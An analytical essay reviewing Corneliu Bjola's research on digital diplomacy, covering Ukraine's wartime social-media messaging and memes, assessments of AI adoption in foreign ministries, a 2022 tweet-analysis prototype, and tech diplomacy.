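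In *Blended diplomacy* (2022), Rebecca Adler-Nissen and Kristin Anabel Eggeling object to the idea of a mixture, arguing that digital devices are now so common that nobody can practically separate digital diplomacy from the traditional kind. They watched diplomats at work in Brussels and interviewed ambassadors, attachés, spokespersons and interpreters. In *Practices of ‘Posthuman Diplomacy’ in the Digital Age* (2025), Bicchi uses the smartphone to explain how their view differs from Bjola and Manor's, in which the phone is a tool that a diplomat can pick up or set aside, while for Adler-Nissen and Eggeling it has become more like a prosthesis.

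One of Bjola and Coplen's own examples favours the blended view. During the closing session of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, negotiators in the hall texted people on the platform, urging them to call a recess. The meeting was held in person, long before the pandemic, but was already partly digital. "Hybrid" describes poorly what diplomats do once a meeting starts, though it is still a more useful word than "blended" for a ministry deciding which meetings to hold online, because online and in-person meetings need different arrangements.

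### Ukraine's two wartime voices

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine has used social media to keep foreign publics on its side. *Public diplomacy in the crossfire* (2025), an *International Affairs* article by Bjola and Alicia Fjällhed, a researcher at Lund University, examines how Ukraine presents itself on social media. It analyses 145 posts that many users reacted to or shared.

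In posts on the social network Bluesky, Bjola (2025) summarised two modes of Ukraine's "Strategic Self". The Projecting Self conveys resilience, democratic values and solidarity, while the Distancing Self exposes and delegitimises aggression. A film of volunteers reopening a school would fit the first mode, and photographs of an apartment block after a missile strike, with Russia named as the culprit, would fit the second.

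The Projecting Self became dominant in calmer, stabilising phases of the war, when Ukraine was reinforcing unity and shared values, and the Distancing Self was more prominent when the war was more intense. Bjola and Fjällhed also argue that "othering", or defining oneself against others, has a relational side as well as an adversarial one. By setting itself apart from Russia, Ukraine also tells Europeans and Americans that it belongs with them.

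The two sides can undermine each other, which the authors call narrative dissonance. A government that presents itself as humane and then gloats over dead conscripts weakens both messages. Bjola advises governments to adapt to the phase of the war, put credibility ahead of spectacle and avoid sliding into propaganda. This is close to his 2018 argument that a democracy loses moral authority when it copies propagandists.

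Studying high-engagement posts is sensible because most government posts get little attention, and a post that nobody saw is unlikely to have changed anyone's view of Ukraine. But the choice makes it hard to say why the balance shifted. If Ukraine published the same mix of posts every week but foreign users shared more pictures of destruction during a Russian offensive, a sample of the most popular posts would wrongly suggest that Ukraine had switched to the Distancing Self. To rule this out, a researcher would also need the posts that got little engagement.

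Bjola presents the findings as lessons about effective public diplomacy, but all 145 posts were chosen for their popularity, so they are better evidence of which Ukrainian messages foreigners noticed than of how to write one. If hundreds of unpopular posts also matched the phase of the war, matching it would not explain why the popular ones worked.

### Memes and "quantum humour"

Some of Ukraine's most widely shared messages have been humorous memes, which are pictures or short texts that people copy, alter and pass on. One from @Ukraine, the government's official account, presented "living next to Russia" as the worst kind of headache. Users shared it more than 600,000 times, and it reached 55 million views. Its author said the aim was to explain to large, distant audiences that Russia was the problem, not Ukraine or NATO.

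In *The Ukrainian meme machine* (2025), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Bjola and Coplen treat humour as a strategic instrument that Ukrainian state-affiliated actors aim at Western audiences. In an interview for the Reuters Institute's *From memes to morale*, Bjola said this might work because Westerners easily absorb a meme's message when it borrows from something they already know, such as *The Simpsons* or a well-known film.

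The unusual term "quantum humour" is most naturally read as an analogy with quantum physics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, and a measurement finds it in only one. Similarly, a meme has several possible meanings, and each viewer settles on one. In February 2022, for example, a Reddit user posted a meme contrasting how Russian soldiers enter Ukraine with how they leave it. It mocked the invaders, but some people who lacked the context took it as praise for troops who arrive armed and leave the country flourishing.

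The quantum vocabulary is useful as a warning against giving each meme a single fixed message, but it is more elaborate than the warning requires. Many jokes depend on ambiguity, and it is clear without physics that audiences differ. Quantum theory is useful in physics because it gives exact probabilities for what a measurement will find. A quantum theory of memes would be useful in a comparable way if it correctly predicted how many viewers would take a joke each way in cases where an ordinary account of ambiguity got this wrong.

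Other researchers have studied the same jokes without the quantum vocabulary. *No relief from war* (2024) applies humour studies and psychology to the Ukrainian government's memes on X, and finds many types of humour used to seek legitimacy and support abroad and to attack the enemy. Mike Chow of the University of Southern California examined the words and images of 179 tweets from the first year of the invasion. According to Undergraduate Awards' *Things You Should Know* (2026), Chow found that Ukraine's official account had moved into a "carnivalesque" style and made memes a tool of public diplomacy. This kind of evidence can support Bjola and Coplen's central claim, that Ukraine uses humour strategically to reach Western publics, so the claim doesn't depend on the quantum vocabulary.

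Western publics are also only part of the audience for memes about the war in Ukraine, so a joke that puzzles Americans may still work for Ukrainians. Brookings' *Lessons from the meme war in Ukraine* finds memes aimed at Ukrainians at home and abroad, and at the families of Russian soldiers.

### From engagement to influence

Bjola had used quantum ideas once before, for a problem that matters more to his research. In *Getting digital diplomacy right* (2016), he argued that measuring digital diplomacy shapes the kind of impact one finds. This argument doesn't depend on the physics either. If a ministry judges its embassies by retweets, they will write for retweets, and the ministry will conclude that its digital diplomacy is going well.

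His own studies of posts are open to this objection. They record what a government said and, through retweets and other reactions, how much of it people noticed. The headache meme's 55 million views don't show how many viewers already blamed Russia. Chernobrov (2025), in *Strategic narratives and participatory repertoires*, also questions what public participation does to the "success" or "failure" of public diplomacy. When other people remake a government's joke for their own purposes, its popularity is partly due to them.

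Brookings concludes that Ukraine's memes do not seem intended to influence diplomacy directly, though they may help it by strengthening popular support for the war. For memes to lead to weapons deliveries, foreigners would have to change their minds, or at least care more, and their governments would have to notice and act on it. Western governments also had plenty of other reasons to arm Ukraine, starting with the invasion.

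Manor (2026), in *Assessing the Long-Term Impact of Ukraine’s Digital Innovations*, describes work with Moran Yarchi on a result that is easier to observe: which of Ukraine's tactics other foreign ministries will adopt. Adoption would show influence on diplomats, but not on the publics they are trying to reach. To measure influence on those publics, researchers could show Ukrainian posts to a randomly chosen group and compare its opinions with those of a similar group that had not seen them. To connect any change of opinion to a government's decision, they would also need interviews with the officials who made it, or the papers those officials had at the time.

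## Assessments of artificial intelligence in diplomacy

Bjola's writing on artificial intelligence in diplomacy runs from 2019 to 2025, a period when the technology changed a great deal. His first papers on the subject are about visa chatbots and forecasting tools. By 2024 he was writing about systems that might one day negotiate with each other.

### Where adoption would begin

Bjola published a short paper, *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), with the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, and three months later a longer working paper with the same title (2020) for the Emirates Diplomatic Academy. In both, he expected ministries to use artificial intelligence first for structured decisions, such as passport renewals, which are repetitive and follow a settled procedure. Unstructured decisions, such as whether to recognise a breakaway state, are new and depend on judgement.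 Crises fall in between, because ministries have plans for them but events rarely follow the plan.

Bjola called consular work "low-hanging fruit" for AI because it is mostly structured. Chatbots were already helping people with visa applications and consular registration. He also imagines a consulate with a growing backlog and uneven demand for emergency passports, visas and business certificates. An AI system trained on five years of records correctly forecasts higher demand in May and August, but wrongly forecasts it in December. After it recalibrates on the new data, its forecasts help the staff plan, and the ministry introduces it in other consulates.

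The example makes a good case for starting where mistakes do little harm and staff soon notice them. But Bjola invented it, so two correct months out of three are not evidence of accuracy. The task also doesn't need much AI, because five years of monthly totals for three services come to 180 numbers, and a clerk with a spreadsheet could find the busy months.

In 2020 Bjola rated four areas of diplomatic work by how smoothly a ministry could adopt AI in them:

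| Area | Potential | What he thought AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Consular services | Strong | Handle routine applications and find patterns in demand |
| International negotiations | Strong | Answer technical questions about existing agreements |
| Crisis management | Medium | Show what is happening and identify trends |
| Public diplomacy | Medium | Work out which messages reach an audience, and why |

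Bjola's rating for negotiations is odd compared with the others. He justifies it by saying that most decisions in negotiations rely on established procedures, which is truer of customs classification than of peace conferences. His evidence is IBM's Cognitive Trade Advisor, which answers questions about rules of origin, the criteria that determine a product's nationality. An experienced team might need days or weeks to answer the same questions. He makes an exception for subjects such as climate change, where the parties can dispute the data, but these make up a large part of diplomacy.

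Bjola expected ministries to keep AI out of strategic decisions for technical and ethical reasons. The technical reason draws on experiments published in 2000 with expert systems, programs that apply a set of rules to a database. These systems could give useful advice at every level and replace people in operational and tactical decisions, but they had limitations in making strategic ones. The ethical reason is that someone has to be accountable for a decision that goes wrong. This reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on how well the AI performs, whereas expert systems are a poor guide to later AI, which learns from data.

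Bjola also describes "exit points", conditions that might lead a ministry to limit, postpone or abandon AI. One is disappointment with the technology, which had gone through several cycles of enthusiasm and neglect since the 1950s. Ministries, especially in small countries, would lose interest if AI cost too much for what it did. Another is an arms race, which might lead governments to see AI mainly as a security risk and restrict its civilian use. A third is tampering by a hostile party, which might, for instance, manipulate the advice that an AI assistant gives a negotiator during talks.

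Bjola's most original exit point concerns diplomats themselves, who he thought might try to contain the technology or even sabotage it. Constant AI surveillance inside a ministry would expose its staff to political pressure, and an embassy that expected similar surveillance by foreign governments could do little in confidence.

Section 4 of the 2020 paper offers a design framework called TIID, for task, innovation, integration and deployment. A ministry first chooses a task and decides whether AI should replace people or assist them. It then defines the problem, picks a suitable kind of analysis, works out how data will enter the system and how the output will lead to action, and checks that it has the money and skills to run the system. The contents page lists the framework as SIIT, in which the S probably stood for "service", since the paper's last summary has "service improvement" where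 the executive summary has "task improvement".

Bjola applies these steps to a ministry that wants closer cultural ties with its diaspora. The system would combine electoral lists and consular records with social media data to find out what emigrants care about and who influences them. He adds that the ministry must follow local privacy rules. But an authoritarian government could use a file of emigrants' names, interests and contacts to watch its critics abroad, and none of the four steps involves deciding whether a ministry should build one.

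### The 2022 prototype

In the July 2022 working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Diplomatic Crisis Management*, Bjola moved from frameworks to a working model. He asked whether AI could reduce the "fog of war", the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's term for unreliable information in wartime. For diplomats, much of this uncertainty concerns other governments' signals about where they stand on sanctions or weapons deliveries, how firm they are, and what might change their minds.

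He divides the analysis of a crisis into three kinds:

- Descriptive analytics establishes what is happening, for example how far the positions of Ukraine's supporters align.
- Predictive analytics estimates what will happen, such as whether a particular country will support an EU ban on Russian oil and gas.
- Prescriptive analytics recommends what to do, such as whether to lead an effort to lift Russia's blockade of Ukrainian grain.

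The imaginary consulate's forecast was predictive by these definitions, although Bjola had called it descriptive. The prototype is limited to description, which he considers the easiest of the three because it deals with decisions governments have already made.

On 14 July 2022 he downloaded up to 75 tweets from each of 28 accounts, by his count. This produced 3,985 tweets, and he kept the 729 that mentioned Ukraine. He processed them with Orange, a data-mining toolkit from the University of Ljubljana.

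The figures are inconsistent. Twenty-eight accounts with a limit of 75 tweets each would give at most 2,100 tweets. Bjola names exactly 28 countries and organisations, so the 28 probably refers to those, some of which, like the EU, had more than one account. That still doesn't explain how Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, could have 17.15% of the 729 tweets, which is 125 tweets and exceeds the limit of 75.

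Bjola first used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together, and found five themes. The dominant one included "support", "war" and "discuss", which he read as a narrative of solidarity with Ukraine. The individual tweets were scattered, so he judged this narrative to be fluid. He then used network analysis to map the links between words. "Support", "Ukraine", "EU" and "aggression" were closely tied, while "food" and "security" formed a pair outside this core. Finally, he used sentiment analysis, which classifies the emotional tone of a text, and found mostly sadness and anger, with some fatigue and vigour.

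He also looked for the words that distinguished one leader from another. For Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, they included "reconstruct" and "invest". For Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, they included "allies", "defence" and "deter". These findings are plausible, but they would not have been new to any desk officer who followed the news.

The finding of solidarity depends heavily on which accounts were chosen. Apart from Russia and China, the sample is mostly Ukraine, countries near the war, and Western governments and their partners. It leaves out India and every country in Africa and Latin America, so a diplomat couldn't use it to learn how far support extended beyond the West.

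Bjola also writes that the tie between food and security appears to be strengthening and that fatigue appears to be increasing, but he has no earlier sample to compare with this one, so he cannot show a change over time.

Bjola acknowledges that the dataset is small and the techniques are conventional, and he wants to add newspaper stories and official statements. He proposes comparing the system's accuracy and speed with those of experts doing the same tasks, but he did not make that comparison or report any measure of accuracy. The prototype therefore shows that a researcher can quickly sort public statements about a war, but not that it would help a ministry make better decisions.

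Public statements are a particularly poor guide when a government is lying. Bjola mentions the Russian officials who denied before the war that Moscow was planning an invasion. A program that sorts tweets by topic and tone would have recorded these denials without helping the ministry see that they were false.

### Three scenarios for generative AI

ChatGPT came out four months after the prototype and drew attention to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on request. In a 2024 article on how this could affect diplomacy, Bjola and Manor distinguish horizontal acceleration (how many areas of diplomacy a new technology affects) from vertical acceleration (how deeply it affects them). A ministry that used AI for a little drafting in every department would have high horizontal but low vertical acceleration.

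They describe three scenarios:

- In Dedalus, generative AI affects only a few areas and mainly changes diplomats' daily routines.
- In Heracles, AI systems deal with one another and human diplomats become mere messengers, which Bjola and Manor call "the end of diplomacy".
- Pygmalion lies between the two, and they expect many ministries to end up there.

The two extremes are useful because they give ministries something definite to aim for or avoid. Pygmalion is too broad to be much of a prediction. It would fit both a ministry that had completely automated its consulates but left its negotiators' work unchanged and one where everybody used AI a little, although the two would need very different rules and training.

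The article belongs to a special issue of the journal *Place Branding and Public Diplomacy*. Several contributors to the issue are more sceptical, as Rauhut Kompaniets describes in an overview for the Place Brand Observer. Efe Sevin and M. Evren Eken doubt that AI is the next big "turn" in international relations, because diplomacy depends on trust, empathy and communication between people. Luigi Di Martino and Heather Ford point out that AI tends to give confident answers, while diplomacy often benefits from ambiguity.

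Ambiguity is the weaker objection to Heracles, since a language model can write a vague communiqué if asked. Trust is a more serious problem. An agreement between two AI systems binds nobody until their governments accept it, and each government has to believe that the other will keep its word. Ministers could come to approve such agreements as a formality, but the technology would not force them to.

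Bjola and Manor's second article in the issue, *First contact* (2025), is more practical. It returns to the aim of the 2022 prototype under a new name, digital diplomatic intelligence. They define this as the use of big data and digital analysis to reduce geopolitical uncertainty and give diplomats timely guidance. According to Rauhut Kompaniets, they stress that using AI in this way depends on data quality, algorithmic design and ethical collaboration.

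### How the predictions have held up

Foreign ministries now use AI for much more than consular work. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists drafting speeches, sorting consular emails, analysing video of UN Security Council debates and detecting early signs of conflict. In the Bloomberg opinion column *AI reshaping diplomacy*, Vaswani (2026) adds that the US State Department uses AI to translate and summarise documents.

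Bjola was right that consular services would be an early and natural use of AI. But the uses he discussed in 2020 did not include drafting, and writing a speech is hardly a structured decision. His scheme covers types of decisions, while diplomats spend much of their day reading and writing. An official can check and correct a draft before anyone acts on it, so a ministry can use AI for drafting without first deciding how much to trust its judgement.

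Bjola's expectation about strategy has held up only in part. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built a searchable database of speeches, transcripts and other material, which he calls a diplomatic second brain. Vaswani reports that he insists "you cannot delegate accountability", which is close to Bjola's ethical argument. But Balakrishnan uses AI to prepare his own work as foreign minister, so it does have a role at the strategic level. This is consistent with the experiments Bjola relied on, which found that expert systems could help people at every level.

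Balakrishnan built the tool with open-source software, which also makes Bjola's worry about costs in small countries seem less pressing. But Singapore is rich, and a poorer small country might still struggle to find people who could do the same.

Prediction is also in use, though not always by foreign ministries. The World Bank forecasts refugee flows from South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo into Uganda so that governments and aid agencies can prepare housing and schools. These forecasts are closer to the consulate example than to Bjola's question about the Russian oil ban, because they estimate the movements of many people rather than a single government's choice.

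Current uses of AI in diplomacy are broad but mostly shallow. In Bjola and Manor's terms, horizontal acceleration has gone further than vertical acceleration, and AI has spread well beyond the few areas of Dedalus but is nowhere near Heracles.

### Human control, opacity and bias

Bjola's firmest condition for a ministry's use of AI in a crisis is human control. In 2019 and 2020 he wrote that AI could work in a crisis only if humans "retain control over the process". In his 2022 paper he changed this to "some level of control". He does not explain the change, which may be only stylistic, but the second requirement is much weaker, because an official who can switch a system off but otherwise lets it run has some level of control.

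Bjola takes his reasons from a 2019 study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. An AI system may fail badly when a situation differs even slightly from those in its training. Its algorithms are also opaque, so people find it hard to explain how it works or tell whether it is biased.

In 2020 Bjola described a safeguard in which a person vets every recommendation AI makes during a diplomatic crisis. He asked whether ministries could sustain the trade-off between faster AI and AI they can explain, and left the question open. It is hard to answer because lack of time is a large part of why he wants AI in a crisis, and an official with two minutes to check advice that nobody can explain will probably just approve it. A September 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, quotes David Lammy as saying, when he was Britain's foreign secretary, that "diplomacy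 needs machine speed".

Bjola pays less attention to bias. He mentions it as a danger in the 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers, but he did not test the prototype for it, and the prototype's sample leaned heavily towards the West. At a Harvard seminar, summarised in the Belfer Center's *AI and Diplomacy*, he also raised data privacy, security and the gap in power between countries with advanced AI and those still developing it.

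Bjola's work on AI in diplomacy only touches on loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an advanced system. In 2020 he called superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every domain, a merely theoretical construct. He also borrowed a pessimistic scenario in which machines make all the important decisions and people become afraid to make their own. In diplomacy, he thought, this could mean that a ministry trusts its AI over its diplomats abroad. He warned that governments might respond with unequal regulation and a race to the bottom. The papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022 do not discuss a system that resists correction or pursues aims its makers did not intend.

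### Tech diplomacy

In 2020 Bjola argued that AI belonged to diplomacy only as a tool, and that AI as a subject of negotiation, or as a force that reshapes the international order, was more a matter for foreign policy. His work on tech diplomacy no longer makes this distinction. In *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) write that more than two dozen countries have appointed tech diplomats since Denmark began doing so in 2017.

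They define tech diplomacy as diplomacy that keeps changing as technology does and is polylateral, meaning that states deal with companies, scientists and civil society groups as well as with one another. They say it relies on "innovation power", the ability to create, regulate and integrate new technologies, while science diplomacy relies on knowledge and digital diplomacy on information.

However, creating a technology and regulating it are different abilities. The European Union tries to set AI rules that companies elsewhere will follow, whereas the United States has more AI companies. If both are exercising innovation power, the term can't help explain which will prevail when they disagree.

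Bjola and Kornprobst propose studying the field through a triangle of technology, agency and order. Agency covers who takes part and how they deal with one another. Order includes formal rules, unthinking habits and the distribution of technological capabilities. In the same collection, Bjola and Csernatoni apply this approach to the EU–US Trade and Technology Council. They conclude that the two sides would need to coordinate their formal rules and unspoken assumptions more closely to get better results.

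Bjola's November 2025 essay identifies four frictions that make technology hard to govern:

- Treaties take years to negotiate, while new AI models appear every month.
- Private companies design infrastructure that whole societies depend on, which makes it unclear who governs.
- A few countries and companies control the chips, cloud computing and data that everyone else needs.
- The EU, China and the United States base their rules on different values.

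He illustrates the power of companies by comparing the combined market value of the ten largest technology firms, $18 trillion, with China's GDP. This comparison has the same flaw as the one between Denmark and Facebook.

Bjola thinks quantum computing may worsen all four frictions. He contrasts AI's "incremental" improvements with the sudden leap of a quantum computer that could break today's encryption. A government could collect another country's encrypted cables now and read them once it had such a machine, so ministries need stronger encryption before one exists. The advice is sound, but "incremental" is an odd word for AI, given that he wrote in 2020 that every existing AI application was narrow and by 2024 was imagining the end of diplomacy with Manor.

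Bjola expects a "managed polycentrism", in which rival systems coexist and diplomats preserve common standards where they can, rather than a single global order or complete fragmentation. As an example of what is possible, he cites the new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, where he says technical necessity overcame political tension. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology led that work, so the example also shows how far one powerful country can define common standards.
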